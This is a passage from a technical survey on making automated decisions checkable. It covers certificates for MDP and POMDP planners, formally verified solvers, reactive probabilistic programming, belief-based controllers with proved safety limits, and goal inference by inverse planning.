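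The program returns a 20% probability of complications, which is half of 40%. But the problem described in the paper is to find the probability for a patient with a headache, which is 12.5% of 40%, or 5%. The program uses the headache to make the diagnosis but doesn't condition on it in its last line, so it calculates the risk as if everyone had received a positive diagnosis.

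## Planners whose answers can be checked

Dappl's proofs cover both the search for a policy and the inference, but they are proofs on paper, and dappl can solve only small problems. Larger problems need faster planners that use heuristics, floating-point arithmetic and sometimes neural networks, and nobody may ever prove these planners fully correct. The agent's choices would then depend on an unverified search again, even if its program were clear. But the search doesn't need verifying if a small trusted program can check a certificate delivered with the answer.

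### A certificate worked by hand

In one example, an MDP has one state and two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. Action b gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. An untrusted planner returns the policy of always choosing a, along with 10.5 as a claimed upper bound on the value of any policy.

To test the claim, the checker takes one Bellman step. It computes the value of the best action, assuming that the situation afterwards is worth the claimed 10.5:

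max(1 + 0.9 × 10.5, 2) = 10.45

The result is no higher than 10.5, which proves the claim. A second step would give 10.405, and further steps can only lower the figure. With discounting, repeated Bellman steps always converge to the value of the best policy, so that value can't be above 10.5. The checker would reject a false claim such as 9.5, because the step would give 9.55, which is higher.

The checker also evaluates the recommended policy, which always chooses *a*. Its value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, so v is 10, which is within 0.5 of the best possible value. The policy is actually the best one, but proving that would take a tighter bound.

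With more states, the certificate is a list of numbers V(s), one for each state, and the checker tests whether

$$V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

for every state s and action a, where γ is the discount. An MDP with 1,000 states and two actions has 2^1000 policies that depend only on the state, but this check needs only 2,000 comparisons.

### When waiting is free

Without discounting, one Bellman step may not be enough to check a planner's answer. Suppose an agent can wait, which changes nothing, or jump, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise fails for good. Its best chance of success is 0.5. If a planner returns 1 as a lower bound on that chance, the incorrect bound still passes a one-step Bellman check, because waiting leads back to the same state, which the planner has given a value of 1.

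Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* by adding a second number for each state, an upper limit on the distance to the goal along actions that support the claimed value. The checker rejects a claim of 1 because only waiting supports it, and waiting never brings the agent closer to the goal. It accepts a claim of 0.5 because jumping also supports that value and can reach the goal in one step.

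Their certificates give upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal and on expected reward, for any finite MDP. They proved in Isabelle that a valid certificate guarantees its bounds, and generated the checker's code from the proof. They also extended Storm, a model checker (a program that computes such probabilities), to produce certificates. Rounding errors made many of the first certificates invalid. Rounding each bound in the safe direction and smoothing the calculation fixed much of the problem, and failed checks helped the team find bugs in their additions to Storm.

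### Proving the solver correct

The alternative is to verify the solver. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, point out that the most widely used algorithm, value iteration, can give arbitrarily wrong answers because it usually stops when its estimates barely change. Suppose a process has one chance in ten million of reaching its goal at each step, and the same chance of failing for good. The true probability of success is 0.5. But if the estimate starts at 0, the first iteration raises it by only 0.0000001, so a solver that stops when changes fall below 0.000001 would return 0.0000001.

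Interval iteration avoids this by computing a lower and an upper bound and stopping when they meet. Kohlen and colleagues proved the algorithm correct in Isabelle and extended the proof to efficient low-level code that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

Verification and checking also work well together. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz verified four algorithms for discounted MDPs. The verified program uses exact arithmetic, which is slow, so they first use a fast unverified solver to find approximate values. The verified program then starts from those values and completes the computation.

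In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) turned to MDPs whose states combine many variables. Their test problem is a ring of computers, each working or broken, where an action can restart one machine. The algorithm approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of simple functions, such as one for each machine. An unverified solver finds the weights by linear programming. A verified checker then uses the solution of a companion problem, the dual, to confirm that no other weights fit better.

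An approximate answer can pass every check and still be poor. Once the weights have converged, the theorem bounds how far the estimated values can be from the true optimum. With a discount of 0.9, the bound is 18 times the Bellman error, which is the largest change that one Bellman step makes to the estimate. If the simple functions can't describe the problem well, this error will be large and the guarantee weak.

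All four projects used Isabelle:

| Project | What the proof guarantees | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* | A policy within a chosen distance of the best | 40 of 47 competition problems with the fast solver's help; at most 27 for any one exact algorithm without it | About 13,000 lines of definitions and proofs |
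| Schäffeler and Abdulaziz | A limit on the error of the estimated values | A ring of 19 computers, with 524,288 states, in 92 seconds | About 20,000 lines, two thirds of them for generating code |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Correct bounds from every valid certificate | 396 of 447 problems; the checker usually takes under 30 seconds for up to a million states | Certifying and checking roughly doubles the running time |
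| Kohlen and colleagues | Correct bounds on the probability of reaching a goal | 49 problems with one million to 100 million states | As fast as unverified code |

Writing such proofs also exposes mistakes in published algorithms. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to correct a definition in the algorithm they verified for the ring of computers. Kohlen and colleagues mention an omission in the published pseudocode for another algorithm. It affects only one of 78 standard test models, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

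None of these proofs covers every step from a model to a decision. In both 2025 projects, the software that reads a model description and builds the MDP is unverified. A planner for probabilistic programs would need a verified compiler for this step.

Later work covers more kinds of goals. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) handles several requirements at once, including ones about endless behaviour, such as returning to a charging station again and again. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) adds an opponent. Its certificates describe a large set of policies that all meet the requirement with at least a given probability, whatever the opponent does. An agent can therefore adapt its policy within this set while acting, without a new certificate.

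### Bounds for partially observed problems

In a POMDP, the values must satisfy the Bellman inequality for every belief, not just every state. As *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) notes, there are uncountably many beliefs, so a checker can't check them one by one. No algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP, but a planner can still supply upper and lower bounds on the optimal value.

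Assuming that the agent sees the state gives an upper bound on the value of the best policy, as in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020). The value of any policy the agent could actually follow is a lower bound. In the version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door, an agent that sees the tiger gets 10. With unlimited time and no discounting, listening until one side leads by three roars averages about 5.2, so the best policy is worth between about 5.2 and 10.

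A certificate can narrow this gap. The problem is symmetrical, so one bound for each lead in roars is enough:

| Lead | Claimed upper bound | Payoff from opening a door | Most the agent can get by listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | −45 | −1 + 6.3 = 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.3 | −6.5 | −1 + 0.745 × 7.9 + 0.255 × 5.3 = 6.24 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 6.7 | −1 + 0.829 × 9.4 + 0.171 × 6.3 = 7.87 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | At most −1 + 10 = 9 |
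| 4 or more | 10 | Below 10 | At most −1 + 10 = 9 |

The decimals in the last column are the probabilities that the next roar raises or lowers the lead. In every row, the claimed bound is at least as high as the value of either action, so no policy can average more than 5.3. Waiting for a lead of three is therefore within about 0.1 of the best possible average. The argument works without discounting because none of the bounds is negative. The last row covers infinitely many beliefs with a single argument, but most POMDPs don't have a structure that allows this.

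*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) explains that some point-based solvers, such as SARSOP, compute upper and lower bounds on the optimal value from beliefs that a good policy would encounter. If the bounds are close, the solver's policy is nearly optimal, but this guarantee depends on the solver's code being correct unless a verified program checks the bounds.

### Checking a finite-state controller

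A planner can also propose a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. For example, a policy that waits for a lead of three before opening a door needs only five memory states, one for each smaller lead: two left, one left, none, one right and two right. Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain, so the controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain, an MDP with one action per state. A model checker can compute the controller's value in polynomial time.

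Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use this to check the proposals of a sampling-based planner. In their example, a robot on a small grid sees the colour of its cell but not its position. Each move has a 10% chance of leaving the robot where it is. The requirement is a probability above 0.7 of staying on the grid and avoiding bad cells for ever. The procedure has three steps:

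1. The first controller keeps moving right. Storm finds that four successful moves, which have a probability of 0.66, take the robot off the grid.
2. The system takes this failing path and asks the sampling planner what it would have done at each point along it.
3. The revised controller has four memory states. It moves right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells. Storm computes a safety probability of 0.729 and accepts it.

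Bad advice from the sampling planner can't make the system accept a wrong answer, but it can keep the system from finding an answer. In a corridor where the robot has to move right 50 times, the system found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while a competing tool, PAYNT, failed to find one within ten minutes. Storm solved the same problem by itself in one second. On five random 20 × 20 grids, the new system never reached a safety probability of 0.5, while PAYNT reached it on four.

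A neural network can also make the proposals. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to act, extract a small controller that imitates it, and compute the controller's value exactly. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, a three-state controller had a 58% chance of success, compared with 40% for the best controller from a leading conventional solver. The network succeeded in about 61% of simulations, so replacing it with a checkable controller reduced the success rate only slightly. On a rock-sampling problem, the conventional solver did better.

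These evaluations show what a controller achieves, but not how much better another policy might be. They also rely on Storm, which is unverified. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates could be used to check its results, since they work for Markov chains too.

### Learned proposals inside a sampler

Neural networks can also speed up inference. A network trained on simulated cases looks at the observations and proposes likely explanations x, and importance sampling corrects for its biases with the weight

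$$w(x) = \frac{p(x, \text{observations})}{q(x)}$$

where p is the probability under the program and q is the probability that the network proposes x. Nobody needs to trust the network for the weighted averages to approach the correct values, as long as it sometimes proposes every explanation that the program considers possible. But as with other samplers, this holds only in the limit.

Suppose an action pays 5 normally and −1,000 if there is a hidden hazard. Given the observations, the hazard has a probability of 1%, so the action is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05. If the network proposes the hazard only once in 100,000 samples, a run with 1,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time, and the agent will value the action at 5. In those runs the weights will be about equal, so the usual test for a poor proposal, which looks for a few dominant weights, won't detect the problem. If the hazard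 does appear once, its weight will be large enough to raise its estimated probability to about 50%.

A bad proposal can lead a sampler to produce a convincing wrong number, whereas in a certificate scheme it leads to a rejection or a loose bound. Verifying the sampler's code doesn't solve this, because even a perfectly implemented sampler can miss a rare event. Slides from the Lean proof assistant project (2026) describe one set of verified samplers, SampCert, which Amazon uses to protect privacy in data analysis.

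One remedy is to draw a tenth of the samples from the program's prior, its distribution before any observations. If the hazard's prior probability is also 1%, the chance of missing it in 1,000 samples falls from 99% to 36%. That is still far too high for a loss of 1,000.

### Proofs written by AI

A machine-checked proof is a certificate. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but the proof assistant's small kernel checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. The main obstacle has been the labor required. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

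AI has sharply reduced this effort in some cases. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that translating OpenAI's 166-page proof into checkable form by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but the saving would still be large if the factor were much smaller.

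Similar results exist for software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human labour and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof assistant to another, with proofs that the translations were correct.

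The savings haven't reached most software. In May, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reported that verified code was still too expensive for most production use. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that language models working in Isabelle benefited from its large library but could be stubborn and were slowed by long build times. These findings matter for planners because the verified MDP solvers are written in Isabelle.

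Verifying the solver directly would be more practical if proofs took less work. Kohlen and colleagues point out that certificates let programmers keep improving an unverified solver without redoing any proofs. This advantage shrinks if an AI can repair the proofs after each change. Certificates would remain useful for planners that contain large neural networks, because it is hard even to state what such a network should do.

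People would still have to decide what to prove. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the important work will be defining what "correct" means. For example, Kohlen and colleagues' theorem about their final code guarantees that the true probability lies between the two bounds, but a program that always returned 0 and 1 as its bounds would satisfy it too. They proved separately that the bounds converge in exact arithmetic, and tested that the real code's bounds do. A reviewer who saw only that the proof had passed might not notice that the theorem doesn't guarantee the bounds are close together.

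### Valid certificates for the wrong problem

In the one-state example, the certificate depends on the model, the utility and the length of the task. If action a actually ends the task half the time, always choosing it is worth only 1.82, and b is better. If b's reward should have been 12 instead of 2, the bound of 10.5 is false. If the agent has time for only one action, b gives twice the reward of a. The original certificate would still pass its check in all three cases, because the checker uses only the problem it was given.

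*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone can't, in general, certify that an agent will reach its goal with probability 1, because there could always be a trap too rare to have shown up yet. It also proves that certification is possible if a minimum for the nonzero transition probabilities is known, but that minimum has to come from knowledge of the world, not from the samples. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, 459 trials of an action that never lead to a particular trap are enough to rule out that transition with 99% confidence.

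The planner may also run out of time. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, neither of their two main methods produced a valid certificate within 15 minutes per attempt for 51 of the 447 problems. An agent that has to act sooner needs a fallback policy checked in advance.

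## Hand-written controllers that consult an inference engine

The simplest fallback for an agent that runs out of planning time is a rule that a person wrote in advance. Some systems rely entirely on such rules. An inference engine computes the belief state and a hand-written controller turns it into an action, so there is no search result to check. In the tiger problem, for example, the controller could open a door if the probability that the tiger is behind the other door exceeds 0.9, and listen otherwise.

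A rule based on beliefs adapts to a change of sensor better than a rule based on readings. When hearing is 85% accurate, this controller waits for a lead of two roars, meaning two more from one door than from the other. If the accuracy falls to 65% and someone updates that number in the program, the same rule waits for a lead of four, and opening a door then earns 1.5 on average. A controller that always waited for a lead of two would open a door at a belief of 78% and earn −14.7 on average.

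### A robot with inference in the loop

Engineers write aircraft fly-by-wire and engine-control software in synchronous languages such as Lustre and SCADE. These languages treat time as a series of steps on a shared clock, and they restrict programs so that the compiler can guarantee they run without deadlock and in bounded time and memory. *Reactive Probabilistic Programming* (Baudart, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) introduces ProbZelus, which adds random choices, observations and inference to a synchronous language.

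Their main example is a robot that has to reach a target. It gets a noisy accelerometer reading at every step and a GPS position only now and then. In simplified notation, and without the starting values, the program looks like this:

```
proba motion(u, acc, gps) = x where
  x = sample(gaussian(A * previous(x) + B * u, motion_noise))
  observe(gaussian(acceleration(x), acc_noise), acc)
  if gps has a reading: observe(gaussian(position(x), gps_noise), gps)

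node robot(acc, gps) = u where
  x_dist = infer(motion(u, acc, gps))
  u = regulator(mean(previous(x_dist)))
```

In the model, the robot's state x (its position, velocity and acceleration) depends on its previous state and on the command u, and the sensors measure parts of the state with some error. At each step, the engine updates its distribution over the state, and the controller computes a command from the mean of the previous distribution. The command is then an input to the next round of inference. Baudart and colleagues call this arrangement "inference in the loop". Later readings can change the engine's estimate of where the robot was, but not the commands the controller has already sent.

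The controller can access `x_dist` but not `x`. A type checker keeps the probabilistic and deterministic parts of a program separate, and only `infer` connects them. A programmer therefore can't accidentally write a controller that depends on the robot's true position, which would be a mistake like `lift(key_mug)`.

The regulator is a standard formula from control engineering. It can safely treat the mean as the true state here, and it gives the best possible commands, because the robot's motion is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the penalty grows with the square of the error. In the tiger problem, by contrast, an agent that treats the most likely state as certain loses 45 on average. The regulator would fail in other settings. Suppose the robot has to drive through a doorway, and the engine correctly computes a 50% chance that it is a metre too far left and a 50% chance that it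 is a metre too far right. The mean position is in line with the doorway, so the controller drives straight ahead and hits the wall in both cases.

### Exact inference in constant memory

A controller may run for months, so its engine can't store every past reading or slow down as readings accumulate. Sequential Monte Carlo meets this requirement, but at every step it runs the whole model once for each weighted guess, so adding guesses to improve accuracy takes more time.

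ProbZelus also offers a hybrid method called delayed sampling. Each guess keeps random variables as formulas for as long as it can and draws a number only when exact calculation becomes impossible. One of the benchmark programs shows how this works. It tracks an object that moves by a random amount with variance 1 at each step, using readings whose errors also have variance 1. If the current belief is a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the engine updates it after a reading y as follows:

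$$k = \frac{v+1}{v+2}, \qquad m' = m + k\,(y - m), \qquad v' = k$$

The new belief is again a bell curve, so one guess is enough to get the exact answer. The variance soon settles at about 0.62. The mean and variance contain everything the past readings imply about the object's present position, so the engine no longer needs the earlier positions.

The original version of delayed sampling kept variables that no longer mattered, so its memory use grew with every step. Baudart and colleagues reorganised the links between variables so that the engine can discard the ones it no longer needs. With this streaming version, the robot program uses a constant amount of memory.

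Some programs still need more and more memory. One example keeps referring to the object's starting position, so the engine has to store the whole chain of positions from there to the present. Another never observes anything. The programmer can fix such cases by forcing the engine to sample a value, which loses some accuracy.

*Statically Bounded-Memory Delayed Sampling for Probabilistic Streams* (2021), a follow-up paper, replaces this case-by-case reasoning with a check on the program's code. The paper gives the exact conditions under which memory stays bounded, and any program that passes the check meets them. The robot program passes. A tracker whose sensor sometimes gives invalid readings fails, although it used constant memory in 500-step tests. The probable reason is that a long run of invalid readings, which is too rare to appear in a short test, would leave a long chain of positions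 without observations. The check also rejects a mapping program whose memory is bounded.

Baudart and colleagues measured speed by running seven programs for 500 steps, up to 1,000 times each, and found that the time per step stayed nearly constant. For the robot and two other programs, streaming delayed sampling needed only one guess to reach the target accuracy. Sequential Monte Carlo could process two to four times as many guesses in the same time, but this didn't make up for its lower accuracy. In the mapping program, sequential Monte Carlo missed the target even with 15,000 guesses, which already made it ten times slower than streaming delayed sampling. These tests ran on a server with 32 processors, so they don't show whether a small on-board computer would meet its deadlines.

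### Later work on the compiler and the engine

Baudart and colleagues proved by hand that compiling a ProbZelus program preserves its meaning. Their semantics required each equation to come after the ones it depends on, but synchronous languages let programmers write equations in any order, and the compiler sorts them near the end. Baudart, Mandel and Tasson (2023) removed this restriction in *Density-Based Semantics for Reactive Probabilistic Programming* by describing a probabilistic program as a function that takes random numbers and returns a result with a weight. They proved that the new semantics agrees with the old one, and used it to prove correct a program transformation for models that combine a changing state with fixed unknowns, such as a robot's position and a map. A verified compiler for the whole language would need similar proofs for its other steps.

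*Inference Plans for Hybrid Particle Filtering* (2024) introduces Siren, a language in which programmers can write a plan that marks which variables the engine must keep exact and which it should sample. Before the program runs, an analysis determines whether the engine can follow the plan in every execution. With a suitable plan, the engine reached its target accuracy on average 1.76 times as fast as with the default plan, and up to 206 times as fast. A developer could also keep a rare hazard exact, so that the engine can't miss it just because no sample included it.

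*Reactive Knowledge Representation and Asynchronous Reasoning* (Kohaut, Flade and Eggert, 2026) presents Resin, a language that keeps all inference exact and saves time by recomputing only the parts of a model that new information affects. Resin groups calculations by how often their inputs change. In simulations of drone swarms, this was several orders of magnitude faster than inference that ignores these differences.

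### Programs that test their own beliefs

A controller can also use beliefs to decide which part of its program to run next. ALLEGRO, a robot-control language by Belle and Levesque, in *ALLEGRO*, was an early example. In one program, a robot has to stop between 2 and 6 units from a wall. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
until belief(2 <= h <= 6) > 0.8:
    until belief(|h - mean(h)| < 0.4) > 0.8: read sonar
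    move forward by mean(h) - 4
```

Here h is the distance to the wall. The robot uses its sonar until it is 80% sure of the distance to within 0.4 units, then moves towards the middle of the target zone, and repeats this if necessary.

The rule is easy to read, but it is hard to tell from it how many sonar readings the robot will need. The sonar's error has a standard deviation of 4, so the robot needs about 165 readings to become that certain. Its next move adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, which makes most of this precision useless. About 12 readings would have been enough to reach the target zone with 80% confidence. The sample run in the paper takes only two readings before each move, so its sonar must be much more accurate.

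Software that treats a sensor signal as a fact can be dangerous. According to Atkinson, in *A Language and Logic for Programming and Reasoning with Partial Observability*, the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software registered a landing about 40 metres above the ground and switched off the engine. The touch sensors had probably given a false signal when the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the software stored that signal and acted on it later. In a belief program, the programmer can instead make the engine stop only if the lander is on the ground in every state consistent with the readings. A proof that this rule is safe still depends on a correct description of the sensors' errors, including errors when the legs unfold.

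*Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) extends this approach from possible states to probabilities. Its language, pBLIMP, has an `infer` statement that works like `if` but tests the probability of a condition. An ordinary `if` can't use hidden variables, just as the robot's controller in ProbZelus has no access to `x`.

### A proved limit on a medical decision

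Their main example is a program that treats a patient for a made-up disease:

```
sick = sample(true with probability 0.9)
in_care = true
while in_care:
    infer (p(sick) > q):
        medicine: cures a sick patient with probability 0.25
        test = sample(correct result with probability 0.95)
        observe test
    else:
        in_care = false
```

The program repeats the treatment and the test until the probability that the patient is sick is no higher than a chosen limit q. The engine computes this probability from the test results:

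| Test results, each after a dose | Probability that the patient is sick |
|---|---|
| None yet | 90% |
| Negative | 9.9% |
| Positive, negative | 12.5% |
| Negative, positive | 60% |
| Negative, negative | 0.4% |

If q is 1%, a patient usually needs two negative tests in a row to go home. The programmer doesn't have to work this out, because it follows from the limit and the model.

In most probabilistic languages, `observe` conditions on one known result, but in pBLIMP it creates a branch for every possible result, each with its own probability and updated belief. This lets us analyze how the program will behave before anyone has seen a test result. The analysis requires nested inference, which is inference about a process that itself contains inference. It can't be done by listing every run, because the loop has no fixed limit.

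Gürtler and Kaminski prove that beliefs in pBLIMP are accurate. Among all runs that end with a given belief state, the share in which the patient is sick equals the probability of sickness in that belief state. They then give rules for working backwards through a program to find the average final value of any non-negative quantity, such as the probability that a discharged patient is sick. For `observe`, the rule averages over the possible results. For `infer`, it follows whichever branch the current belief selects. The calculation resembles the formula for the value of a belief in a POMDP, except that the programmer's rule replaces the search for the best action.

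For the loop, they use an invariant, a quantity whose average can't rise from one pass to the next:

$$I = \begin{cases} q & \text{while the patient is in care}\\ P(\text{sick}) & \text{after discharge}\end{cases}$$

There are three cases to check:

1. If the patient has left, nothing changes.
2. If the patient is in care and P(sick) is above q, the program gives another dose and another test. The patient stays in care, so I is still q.
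3. If the patient is in care and P(sick) is at most q, the program discharges the patient. I changes from q to P(sick), which is no higher.

I starts at q, so the probability that the program ever discharges a sick patient is at most q. This holds for every q, every sequence of test results and any number of passes. When q is 1%, the actual probability is only about 0.5%, because beliefs usually fall well below q when they cross it.

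The proof is on paper, and pBLIMP has no implementation yet. The rules for programs without loops are largely mechanical, but a person has to find an invariant for each loop. For ALLEGRO's style of program, *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) proves that a computer can always decide temporal properties with a fixed bound on the number of steps.

### What the author has to foresee

The theorem about discharges can hold even for a bad program. If q is 0, for example, the program never discharges anyone, because neither the medicine nor the test is perfect, but the theorem still holds. The program also assigns no penalty to the medicine or to time in care, so it can't weigh them against the risk of sending a sick patient home. Whoever chooses q has to make that trade-off, which a planner would have made from utilities.

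People often make such choices less well than a planner would. In the tiger problem with unlimited time and no discounting, a planner would find that the agent should wait until it has heard three more roars from one side than from the other. A threshold of 0.9 looks sensible, but it makes the agent open a door after a lead of two.

A hand-written controller also can't handle a situation that its programmer left out. If the medicine doesn't work for some patients, the program can only give them more of it. A planner with a second medicine in its model could switch without an explicit instruction. *Probabilistic Planning by Probabilistic Programming* (Belle, 2018) describes a compromise that ALLEGRO inherits from an older language, GOLOG. The programmer can write a partial program and leave some of the choices to a planner. Those choices would then need checking again, but the fixed parts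 of the program would limit what the planner could do.

A controller without a planner still depends on the model. The patient program assumes that each test has its own independent 5% chance of error. Suppose instead that the test never detects the disease in 5% of patients and is always right for the rest. Its accuracy for sick patients is still 95%, but repeating it no longer helps. The program sends patients in the first group home after two negative tests, and 0.9 × 0.75², or 51%, of them are still sick. At least 2.5% of all patients would go home sick, despite the proved limit of 1%.

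People can check finite-state controllers found by search as well as hand-written rules, and Gürtler and Kaminski's calculus would apply equally to a threshold that a planner had chosen. The advantage of a hand-written rule is that its author can usually explain what it is for, so a reviewer can compare the program with its purpose as well as with a formal requirement.

### When the engine only approximates

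Gürtler and Kaminski's proof assumes that the engine computes every probability exactly. ALLEGRO's interpreter uses samples, and Belle and Levesque argue for its correctness only in the limit.

With sampling, the program can exceed the proved limit even if the model is right. Suppose q is 1% and the engine estimates each belief from 20 independent samples of the exact posterior. One sick sample would give an estimate of 5%, so the program discharges a patient exactly when none of the 20 is sick. After a single negative test, this happens 13% of the time, although the true probability of sickness is 9.9%. Overall, about 1.5% of patients would go home sick, compared with 0.5% under exact inference.

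The loop makes the problem worse, because an underestimate on any pass can end the treatment too early, while an overestimate only leads to another dose and another test. Estimates that are right on average can therefore still be too low on average at discharge.

One way to keep the guarantee is to discharge patients only when a guaranteed upper bound on P(sick) is at most q. This is enough because the third case of the proof requires only that P(sick) be at most q when the patient leaves. A loose bound would keep some healthy patients in care longer, but it couldn't cause an unsafe discharge. Tools like the one by Zaiser and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds for discrete programs. A statistical bound that holds with 99% confidence at each check would give a weaker guarantee, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of checks.

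## Inferring goals by inverse planning

Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions. It starts with a forward program that takes a goal and produces actions, like the restaurant agent in WebPPL. The inverse program conditions on the observed actions, and the inference engine returns a probability for each goal.

### Two goals and two steps

The calculation is Bayes' rule with a planner supplying the likelihood. If a person takes actions a₁ to a_T in states s₁ to s_T, the posterior probability of a goal g is

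$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

P(g) is the goal's prior probability. The other factors are the probabilities that a planner with goal g would have chosen each observed action.

Suppose a visitor is crossing an open square, modeled as a grid. A café is three steps east, and a museum is two steps east and two steps north. The observer considers both goals equally likely and assumes the visitor picks each step from four directions by softmax with alpha set to 1. The utility of a step is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with it. The visitor steps east and then north.

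| | Café | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood of the step east | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Probability after the first step | 62% | 38% |
| Likelihood of the step north | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Probability after both steps | 26% | 74% |

The first step favours the café, even though it also brings the visitor closer to the museum, because someone going to the museum could equally well have started by going north. The second step makes sense only for the museum. The result depends on how reliable the observer assumes the visitor to be. With alpha at 3, the same two steps give the museum a probability of 99%.

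The observer needs routes for every goal. Shortest routes are easy to find in an open square, but in a maze with locked doors each one requires a search. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences in this way, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both must solve the MDP repeatedly, because each candidate reward function implies different behaviour. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

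### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

A softmax model of choice treats all of an agent's mistakes as random errors in choosing actions. If a walker turns round and goes back, the model can only treat this as a series of random slips. But people often turn back because they didn't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models the mistakes as part of planning, using a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

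The agent program was written in Gen, a probabilistic programming system that lets users customise inference. The world was described in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is used to state facts such as "the agent has a key" and to specify what each action requires and changes.

When the agent needs a plan, it first draws a search budget, the number of states it will examine before giving up. The average budget is 38. It then runs a randomised version of A*, a standard search algorithm that estimates the total cost f of reaching the goal through each state. The estimate is the cost so far plus a guess at the remaining distance. The probability of exploring state s next is

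$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$$

where γ controls the randomness of the search. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the route to the last state it selected and plans again from there. It also replans if it reaches a state that its plan doesn't cover.

To infer the goal, SIPS uses sequential Monte Carlo. Each weighted guess, or particle, contains a goal and a partial plan:

1. SIPS draws the particles' goals from the prior and gives them all equal weight and empty plans.
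2. When an observation arrives, SIPS checks whether a few particles have most of the weight. If so, it copies the heavy ones, drops the light ones and may propose changes to those that remain.
3. It moves every particle forward by one step. A particle whose plan covers its current state simply follows the plan, and only the others run the planner.
4. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation given that particle's predicted state.
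5. It adds up the weights of the particles with the same goal and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

The third step saves most of the work, because the observer doesn't need a complete plan for every goal in advance.

The fourth step heavily penalizes particles that misplace the agent. SIPS assumes that observed positions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 cells, so a particle that places the agent one cell away from its observed position keeps only about 1/3,000 of the weight of one that places it correctly. A few unlucky plans could eliminate the true goal from the particles. The changes proposed in the second step help bring it back, either by switching a particle to a goal near the agent's current position or by replanning from around the time the particle's path diverged from the observations. An acceptance test keeps these changes consistent with the posterior.

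### What the 2020 tests found

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four domains. In Taxi, a driver delivers a passenger. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent tries to reach one of three gems in a maze where each key opens only one door. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an agent with one of 20 possible goals attacks computer servers. This last domain has about 10³⁰ states.

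The main baseline, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, computes a softmax policy for every goal by value iteration. A second version, the "oracle", was given the test paths in advance and concentrated its computation on them, which is impossible in real use. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

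| Domain | Chance | SIPS | Baseline | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 33% | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 33% | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Block Words | 20% | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 5% | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The times come from different computers and programming languages, but the number of states visited shows a similar difference. In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and the baseline 250,000. The baseline did no better than chance there because value iteration hadn't converged. The comparison therefore reflects how much computation planning takes more than the merits of the two models of behaviour.

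Another method, plan recognition as planning, compares the agent's path with the shortest path to each goal. When the agents acted optimally, this method ranked the true goal first at this stage in every test, but it took up to 30 times as long as SIPS.

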